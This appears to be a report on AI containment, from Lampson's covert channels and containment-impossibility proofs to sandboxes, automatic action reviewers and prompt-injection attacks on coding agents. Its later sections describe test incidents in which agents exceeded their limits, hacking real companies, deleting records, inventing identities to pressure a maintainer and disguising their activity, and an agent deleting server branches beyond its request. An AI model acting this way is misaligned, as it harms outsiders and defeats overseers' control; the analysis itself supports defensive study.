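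Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all this. But even reading a file or sharing the processor involves the operating system, so Lampson thought total isolation impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if that program is trusted or also confined. The same condition applies to the outside tools that an AI agent uses.

The operating system has to be one of the trusted programs, and its designers would have to list every channel and block each one. Although Lampson thought the number of channels was large but finite, he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. His own examples covered only the channels he could think of. Even after checking that every listed channel is blocked, designers have no comparable way to check that the list is complete.

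For the known channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides everything the program puts into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system makes the program run at a set pace, slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads where necessary. This can be inefficient. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but could close covert ones only with an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson also mentioned limiting the rate of leakage, a more efficient option for customers who can accept some.

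Whether limiting a covert channel's rate is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, while a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 250,000 years. But the rates add up across instances. A million instances, each leaking a different part of the file, would need only about three months, if someone outside could collect and assemble the parts. A limit that is safe for one instance may therefore be far too loose for a large deployment.

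Confinement in this sense covers only part of what people want from AI containment. Lampson set aside programs that do their job badly, because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. An agent that deletes the wrong records can therefore still count as confined, since it has leaked nothing. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, but many customers want an agent that remembers them.

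### A checker for every program

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that some AI systems are impossible to contain. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, a procedure that can always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether running any given program on a given input will harm people.

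The proof depends on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. If one existed, somebody could write a program that uses the procedure to predict whether the program itself will finish, and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

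Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a harm checker exists that is right about every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T will finish.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and afterwards carries out a harmful act.
4. The new program reaches the harmful act only if T finishes. It is therefore harmful if T finishes and harmless if T runs for ever.
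5. Give the new program to the harm checker. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
6. The checker would thus solve the halting problem for any T and I. Turing proved that impossible, so no such checker exists.

T could be a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To judge the combined program, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

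To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and could carry out at least one harmful act. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

The proof works, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, went further still. A reply from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), traces the core of the argument to a 1953 proof by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has a given property. Engineers, however, deal with particular programs, and some of these are entirely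 predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now supports this reply. They described busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. When they wrote, about 40 candidates with five internal states remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, although there is still no method that works for every size.

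The theorem has even less bearing on a sandbox, because a sandbox works without predicting what a program will do. If the operator has put the harmful act out of reach, the program in step 3 is harmless whether or not T finishes. The paper's definition of "containable" also requires the strategy to let every harmless program run, so a barrier that stops some harmless programs fails the definition even if it stops every harmful one. For instance, an operator who ends every program after an hour does not need to know which ones would have finished.

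The difficulty returns when the same kind of action can be harmful or harmless. An agent may need to send email, and the operator can't block all harmful email without blocking email altogether, so somebody has to judge the messages. The theorem applies most directly to coding agents, since their product is a program that people will run outside the sandbox. CSER suggests engineering an AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, but writing and running new programs is a coding agent's job. A reviewer could still reject any code that is too complicated to understand, which would be safer but would also discard some good code.

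Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but is never zero. Across many deployments, how often such errors would cause at least one failure depends partly on whether the deployments fail together.

The theorem applies to organisations as well as to AI, so it does not show that AI is harder to contain. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine, meaning one that can carry out any program. An office of clerks could therefore run T by hand and then do something harmful. No auditor could correctly judge every possible set of office instructions, yet few people would conclude from this that offices are uncontrollable.

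### An AI system that only answers questions

If operators can't judge everything an AI system might do, they can reduce what it is able to do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. In Lampson's terms, the answer is a legitimate channel, and the operator has closed all the others.

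Masking cannot close that channel, because it requires working out the correct output in advance. A customer can do this for a bill and insist on the result, but anyone who could do it for the answer would not need to ask. The operator can only narrow the channel or check what comes through it.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow only yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries a single bit, so 20 answers can pick one option out of 2²⁰, or about a million. If a chemist designs a drug by asking 20 such questions and following every answer, the system has in effect chosen one design from about a million. Narrowing the channel therefore limits how fast the system can influence events, but a user who patiently asks many questions restores much of that influence.

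Checking works well when an answer is easier to verify than to find. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, however hard it was to find them. A plan for a merger or a military campaign can't be checked this way, and the person reading it may also be open to persuasion. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person played a confined AI and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. The evidence is thin because Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, but it shows that the barrier includes the person who reads the AI's output.

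A person who acts on an AI system's answer acts outside the sandbox, under whatever laws and rules apply to them. Limiting an AI system to answering questions therefore replaces some containment with institutional control.

### Detection and penalties

In the standard example of the principal–agent problem, a company's shareholders cannot observe how hard its managers work. Goldstein's lecture notes, *Moral Hazard*, explain that the shareholders therefore pay for performance, which is only a noisy signal of effort. Economists call the problems caused by such hidden actions moral hazard.

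Motivating a manager can be more expensive when the owner cannot observe effort, as a made-up example shows. Suppose careful work costs the manager the equivalent of $20,000 in time and trouble, and raises a project's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. The owner cannot cut the basic salary, so the only incentive is a bonus for success. Careful work makes the bonus 30 percentage points more likely, so the bonus must be at least $66,667 to make that work worthwhile. The owner then pays $53,333 on average to obtain $20,000 of effort. Now suppose an audit would pass 95 per cent of careful managers and 20 per cent of careless ones. A bonus for passing the audit need only be $26,667, and costs the owner $25,333 on average, plus the price of the audit. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the exact condition under which adding imperfect information of this sort improves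 a contract based on results alone. Roughly, the information must provide evidence about the agent's action that the result does not.

The same reasoning applies to punishment. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be doing something else. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, p the chance of conviction and f the penalty in money. The expected utility of the offence is then

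p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. For an offender who is risk-neutral, and so cares only about the average result, this comes to Y − pf. If the alternative is to gain nothing, the law deters the offence when p × f is greater than Y. In words, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain.

Suppose a company can make $50 million by breaking a rule and has a one-in-three chance of being caught and convicted. A fine of $90 million would cost the company only $30 million on average. The fine must be more than $150 million to deter it.

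A risk-neutral offender responds only to the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment, so a government could save money by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. But Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, that means the offenders like risk, which is a reason to doubt that the policy would work on them. The estimates cover crimes such as burglary and robbery, so they are weak evidence about companies. If companies behave similarly, frequent inspections with moderate fines would deter them better than rare inspections with enormous ones.

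Becker looked for the policy that minimises total losses. Because police, courts and prisons cost money, that policy will usually leave some offences undeterred and some offenders uncaught. This is acceptable for a tax or a parking rule, but it is a poor basis for preventing a harm so large that a single case would be a disaster.

### Penalties larger than the company

In the example above, suppose the company has $100 million in assets, including the $50 million gain. It can lose only $100 million, whether a court fines it $150 million or $1 billion. Its expected penalty is about $33 million, so breaking the rule still leaves it about $17 million better off on average. If it had $100 million on top of the gain, it would have $150 million to lose and would break even on average. A larger fine would not deter the company, but a chance of detection above one in two would.

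Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this situation for accidents. Someone is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders. A person with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from that of offenders who escape detection. Earlier writers had often treated the two as the same. The distinction is useful because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection but not for a lack of assets.

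Shavell found that companies may take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile, as when an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. He also found that they may take too little care once they have started.

The second effect can lead a company to spend too little on containment. Suppose an AI company could cause an accident costing the public $1 billion, and a better sandbox would cut the yearly chance of it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent for $5 million a year. The sandbox would prevent $10 million of expected harm each year, so it is worth buying. But a company with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the sandbox would reduce its own expected loss by only $1 million a year, and the company will not buy it. Weil's proposal to penalise near misses is one response to this problem.

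The legal rule also affects whether the company would buy the sandbox. Under strict liability, the sandbox saves the company 1 per cent of its assets each year on average, so the company would buy it only if it had more than $500 million. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing, so the sandbox saves the whole 2 per cent and is worth buying for a company with more than $250 million. These figures treat the cost of care as separate from the company's assets, as Shavell's model does. Shavell proves the general result that companies start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under a negligence rule than under strict liability. However, a court can apply a negligence rule only if it can determine what proper care was, which may be hard for a technology that changes every few months.

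Insurance does not easily solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so many people in that position will sensibly buy no insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers forcing them to buy it, or barring anyone with too little money from the activity. Either rule may keep out small firms whose work is worth the risk. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it cannot. An insurer of AI companies would therefore need to be able to inspect their sandboxes.

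### Hidden effort in teams

People outside an organisation often cannot tell which of its members did what. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups in which each member chooses how hard to work and others see only the total result.

Suppose the contractor with 200 clerks from the invoice example takes a $100,000 fine out of a bonus pool that the clerks share equally, so that each loses $500. A clerk could prevent the fine by spending a weekend on extra checks, but would want $600 for the weekend. The checks would save the group $100,000 but save the clerk only $500, so the clerk doesn't do them. This is free riding, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

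No sharing rule can fully eliminate moral hazard in a team whose members divide exactly what they produce. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) models n members whose efforts together determine a reward x. Member i receives a share sᵢ(x), and the shares must add up to x, so an extra dollar of output raises the total of the shares by one dollar. But each member will make the right effort only if they personally gain a full dollar from every extra dollar the team produces. That would require the total to rise by n dollars, which is impossible for any team of more than one.

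Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who can break the budget, by paying the members well if the total reaches a target and keeping the money if it does not. He suggests that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, finds that the remedy does not generally work when the members dislike risk. He shows that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor, works in more cases than any other contract that pays out the whole result, though few employers would find it practical.

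These results help explain why fining a company may have little effect on the people who could have prevented the harm. An AI operator has an advantage because it can check its logs to see what each instance did, rather than relying on the total. Experiments are needed to find out whether penalties have any effect on AI agents.

### What each theory takes for granted

Lampson's rules apply to a program whatever its author wanted, so a barrier that satisfies them works equally well against malice, error and motives that nobody understands. But the barrier must be complete. One that closes 99 routes out of 100 will usually stop a program that tries a route by accident, but it may not stop a program that tries them all, and a capable AI agent can try a great many.

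Penalties can work with much larger gaps than barriers can. In Becker's model, a company with enough assets obeys the law even if two offences in three would go unpunished, because it doesn't know beforehand which ones. But the company must know roughly the odds of punishment, care about the result and have enough to lose. In Shavell's model of strict liability, injurers with low enough assets take no care. An AI instance with no property is in that position unless something else serves as a penalty. A government department may be close to it, since taxpayers pay its fines.

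The theory of barriers also depends on people. Lampson's argument requires a trusted operating system, and by "trusted" he means only that the customer believes it will not leak the data or help another program to do so. The theory does not ensure that this belief is true. The engineers who write the system, the staff who set its permissions and the managers who decide whether to pay for slower, safer operation all have their own interests, and others cannot observe their effort. The AI company in the example above would leave out the better sandbox, although it was available and worth its price to everyone else.

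Containment can still be stronger than the organisation that runs it, at least for a while, because some barriers keep working without attention. A computer with no network hardware stays offline even if its operator becomes careless, whereas someone has to correct a list of permitted addresses whenever the work changes.

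## What developers report from sandboxes in daily use

A computer with no network hardware would be a safe place to run an AI agent, but most of the work people give agents involves their own files, websites and other programs. In May 2026 Anthropic described how barriers had performed under those conditions in three products it had released over the previous two years. Anthropic sells these products, and it could describe only the faults somebody had found. It gave failure rates for its efforts to make Claude behave well but none for the barriers around Claude, so the account is better evidence of how barriers fail than of how often they fail.

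By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it acknowledged it would have refused to do a year earlier. Claude could now do work that had once needed a person or a team, so going without it meant giving up a lot of useful work, but every increase in access also increased the damage it could do. In April, Anthropic held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great. It put more engineering effort into containing its other models than into supervising them.

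### Three products and their barriers

The chat service claude.ai can run programs that Claude writes in a sandbox, which is a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so even a bad mistake cannot damage the files there. But Claude also cannot work in the user's folders, and it loses its workspace when the session ends. Anthropic's main concern with this design was to protect its own servers, and to protect customers from each other.

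Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's computer because a coding agent is of limited use without the user's files, commands and network. At first, Claude could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or went online. Anthropic thought this workable because programmers can usually tell what a command will do. It later added a sandbox that lets Claude change files in the current project without asking but blocks the network by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use. That figure shows how much routine work Claude can do within the sandbox's limits, but not how reliably the sandbox enforces them.

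Claude Cowork is for office workers. Anthropic did not think it reasonable to ask them to judge technical commands, so it chose a barrier that did not depend on their approval. The first version ran Claude inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Claude could see the folder the user had chosen and very little else. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. Cowork can also make a folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions.

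Anthropic soon loosened this design. Cowork did not work at all when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the software that runs Claude's decision-making out of it. Only the code that Claude writes and runs stayed inside. Anthropic also moved out the connectors that link Claude to other programs on the computer, partly because some needed local databases. Anthropic says that moving the decision-making software weakened security only a little, since the virtual machine still limits the files and addresses that Claude's code can reach. That is plausible, and the programmer Willison (2026) has since released sandboxes with the same division. Moving the connectors gives Anthropic's customers more responsibility, because their administrators have to decide which connectors to trust.

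### Approval fatigue

The original Claude Code relied mainly on the user's attention as a safeguard. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single step but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently do object when asked about the work as a whole.

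Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work, though programmers' sessions can be just as long.

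Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. By June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) similarly describe users of the company's coding agent, Codex, who turn off its sandbox or write rules so broad that the sandbox stops very little.

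This is direct evidence on one of the disputed facts, whether operators keep limits that slow them down. Individual programmers often do not keep them. Their employer can remove that choice, as OpenAI (2026) does with rules for Codex that its own staff cannot override. The limits then depend on the employer's willingness to keep them, which may be greater than a tired programmer's.

### Automatic reviewers

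Both companies have responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals to a second AI model. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions in August 2026. The second model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

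A reviewer of this kind is a form of supervision. It has to judge each action, and if it allows useful work, it will sometimes allow harm too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for this trade-off. A quick first check missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, which would have made long jobs tiresome. Adding a slower second check of everything the first had blocked cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of missed dangerous actions to 17 per cent.

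Anthropic states that the reviewer catches about 83 per cent of overeager behaviour, in which Claude tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one case, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program, and Claude also began deleting the shared copies on a server. The 83 per cent figure comes from a test of only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

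In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, or the user's earlier approval of a similar step, as permission for the dangerous step.

Anthropic has since tested the reviewer in other ways, including on attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, invented to test it. Trębacz and colleagues report similar tests of OpenAI's reviewer.

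| Test | Dangerous actions that the reviewer missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the commands in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic: Apollo's invented attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI: invented overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: invented prompt injections | 0.7% to 9.8%, depending on which kinds count |

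The tests used different cases, so the table can't be used to rank the two companies. The worst result was on real actions, which may mean that invented dangers are easier to spot, but with only 52 cases it may also be chance.

In that study, the automatic reviewer did far better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, missing about one in nine, and the testers refused only six of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, an improvement of less than one percentage point over the reviewer alone. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic reviewer is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of important changes to live systems.

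OpenAI reports that in a sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer considered the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee. They add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it judges only requests to leave the sandbox, and such a request can look harmless.

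Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer on, but fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against the latest Claude models with it off, so the test could not show how much the reviewer adds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since its own reviewer cut the success rate from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

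Willison writes that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that worked in 80 per cent of tries despite the reviewer. In a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked Claude from doing so. Rehberger advised running unattended agents inside a container, virtual machine or other sandbox, with limits on their network access.

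### Instructions from a deceived employee

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a set of prepared instructions. The instructions read like routine work, but one step sent secret credentials out of the company. Anthropic ran them 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

In Anthropic's tests of ordinary prompt injection, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, and 100 attempts that adapted to its defences raised this to only 5 or 6 per cent. Those defences rely on detecting a conflict between what the user wants and instructions in other text. In the exercise, the user had supplied the instructions, so there was no conflict to detect.

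Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing, but it did not test this on people. Twenty-five contractors would probably have varied more than 25 runs of one model. One might have asked a question, and the others might then have heard about it.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment can protect against this. If Claude cannot read the credentials, or cannot send them to an unknown address, it makes no difference who gave the instruction or why. Lampson's theory of confinement promises the same advantage, which is probably the best practical argument for it in Anthropic's account. After the exercise, staff shared the working instructions in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. So they added a marker to the discussion that would let them notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

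### What a permitted address allows

Cowork must contact Anthropic's own service to work, so its egress control permitted that address. An outsider reported that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to upload a user's documents to a stranger's account on the same service. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The egress control let the documents through because their destination was on its list of permitted addresses.

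Anthropic now treats each entry on its list as permission to use every function the service offers, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. By the same reasoning, a company that lets an agent contact its bank's website has permitted transfers as well as balance enquiries, unless another control distinguishes between them. Anthropic fixed Cowork by allowing only requests that carry the user's own session credential.

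Other developers limit the functions from the start. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that help maintain software projects. GitHub designed the system on the assumption that the agents will try to misuse whatever they can reach. They receive no passwords or keys, and the operator decides what kinds of change they may propose and how many, for example no more than three in one run. GitHub's software holds the changes until the agent has finished, then checks them before any take effect. This limits the damage from a bad run, but an agent cannot see the effect of one change before proposing the next.

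Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar design for Google's browser. It separates the websites that an agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, and it admits only sites relevant to the task. The user has to confirm purchases, messages and other sensitive steps. Google first released a simpler version, which kept only the list of sites where the agent could act, to see how the limits affected real tasks. Neither GitHub nor Google gives failure figures, so their accounts show what the developers think necessary but not how well it works.

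### Reach and authority

Even a list of permitted functions can be too coarse, as the cancelled gym reservation shows. CoSAI distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it is allowed to do there. A sandbox controls only the first, so it could not have protected the stranger's booking.

Offices make the same distinction. A clerk may have a key to the personnel files to update addresses, but have no right to look up a colleague's salary.

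CoSAI recommends that each permission specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource and under what conditions. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should receive the same authority or less. Somebody has to enforce these rules where the action takes effect, and in the gym's case only the booking service had a record of which reservation belonged to whom. An operator can therefore build an excellent sandbox and still depend on every other organisation whose services its agents use to enforce permissions carefully.

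Developers have not settled whether an agent should have its user's permissions or its own. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) explains Google's approach for business customers, which gives an agent the same access limits as the employee it works for. This stops employees from using an agent to open files they are not allowed to see. But most employees are allowed to do far more than any one task requires, so the rule alone falls well short of least privilege. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes separate accounts for some agents, which let administrators set narrower limits and distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Anthropic suspects the answer will be a blend of the two.

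### Long-tested parts and new ones

Anthropic had itself built the part that failed in Cowork. Its own code was also at fault in three earlier reports about Claude Code, in which a stranger's project could run a program before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement. The virtual machines and other standard tools did not fail in any of the three products. Anthropic says this is because well-equipped attackers were testing those tools long before AI agents existed, and it warns other developers to be wary of custom parts.

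That advice is hard to follow when no standard part fits. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains why the barriers built into Windows did not suit a coding agent. One was meant for programs whose needs are known in advance. Another, a disposable virtual machine, offered strong isolation, but it is not included in the Home edition of Windows, and Codex had to work with the programmer's real files and tools.

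Wiesen's team therefore built its own sandbox from Windows components. The first version was easy to install because it needed no administrator's permission, but its network limit was only "advisory" and some programs would have ignored it. The team replaced it with a version that uses the Windows firewall and needs an administrator's permission during set-up. The stronger barrier made set-up somewhat less convenient for users and took OpenAI a good deal of engineering.

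Microsoft has since announced a common set of barriers for Windows, ranging from restricting a single process to running the agent on a separate computer in the cloud. With these, developers may no longer need to build their own. However, Microsoft announced much of the set as future work, and new standard barriers have not been tested by years of attacks either.

Long testing may not make a tool strong enough to contain a capable agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Standard tools have a good record in Anthropic's products, but the agents there were mostly doing office work and programming, so that record is weak evidence about an agent that searches its own barrier for flaws.

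The choice of sandbox components also affects whether deployments fail independently. If hundreds of companies rely on the same virtual machine software, one flaw in it exposes them all. A custom component is more likely to be flawed, but a flaw in it affects only its owner and the owner's customers.

### Seeing inside the barrier

Cowork's virtual machine shuts out security software, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve a log of events afterwards. It concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

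OpenAI points out that security software typically records that a program started or a file changed, and staff have to work out why. Codex logs help explain why by also recording what the user asked for, which steps were approved and what the network controls blocked. When an alert comes in, another AI agent reads these logs and gives its analysis to the security team. OpenAI does not report how often that agent is wrong.

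Anthropic notes that logs help much less when harm comes through a permitted route, because they then show only a successful, authorised request, as in the hypothetical procurement case. Failed attempts are easier to recognise, and CoSAI recommends that a barrier raise an alert whenever it blocks one. Otherwise an agent could test its limits for weeks without the operator knowing.

Anthropic's account shows how much the quality of these barriers has depended on people outside the company. Anthropic lists four risks that it missed, and its own staff uncovered only one of them, in the exercise with the deceived employee. Outsiders reported the faults in Claude Code and the leak from Cowork, and customers raised the problem with monitoring. Willison praised the account because developers rarely document their sandboxes so thoroughly, and without such documentation it is hard to know how far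 to trust them. Publishing it probably also helps outsiders find more faults.

Some faults went unnoticed for longer. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident during its own testing, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, the month before Anthropic published its account of containment. The runs tested hacking ability and did not involve the three products, but Anthropic was responsible for keeping Claude within its limits in both.

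## Test runs in which agents acted outside their limits

Before releasing a model, developers run hacking tests like the ones Anthropic reviewed, to find out how much damage the model could do. In the usual kind, called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a made-up network and retrieve hidden data. The testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, to see what the model can do without them. During 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real people and companies.

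### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one such case in detail. In a July 2026 exercise, seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge on two simulated networks. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that kept it away from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters.

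AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the task, in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took nearly all of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions happened in one long run. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant for other AI coding tools. When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

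The maintainer refused the code, but a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to the excerpt from AISI's technical report in Willison (2026). AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

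On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had ended every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Few regulators could halt a company so quickly. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI, which had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, took about three days to detect it.

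Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in about one run in five, but that rate is hard to interpret because the runs were not fully independent. Although each agent had its own virtual machine, they could all reach the same public website. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

AISI thinks the agents did all this only to complete the task. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within its limits, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave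 well needed that instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so the incident is not evidence that the sandbox was weak. AISI warns that it observed a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real but still treated the developers as part of the test.

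### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic had meant its own tests to run offline. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside company, Irregular, provided the test environments. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines online, although Claude was told in the prompt that they were offline. In August Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, to the three it had found in July. The first search had missed the records containing it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

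In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abort its task. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copying users' data and deleting records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It then got into a security company's database.

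The remaining incident involved an internal research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from various points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Other developers had similar incidents. The News reported that, according to an August statement from Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model had hacked another company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had also changed the company's internal systems. In another Irregular test, an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose address matched the name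 of the fictional target.

Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Willison quotes a press report that Gemini stopped each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google knew about the hacks in July but confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal contacted it. It had not thought them worth disclosing, because they caused no harm and the model had stopped. The public record of such incidents therefore depends partly on what each company considers worth reporting.

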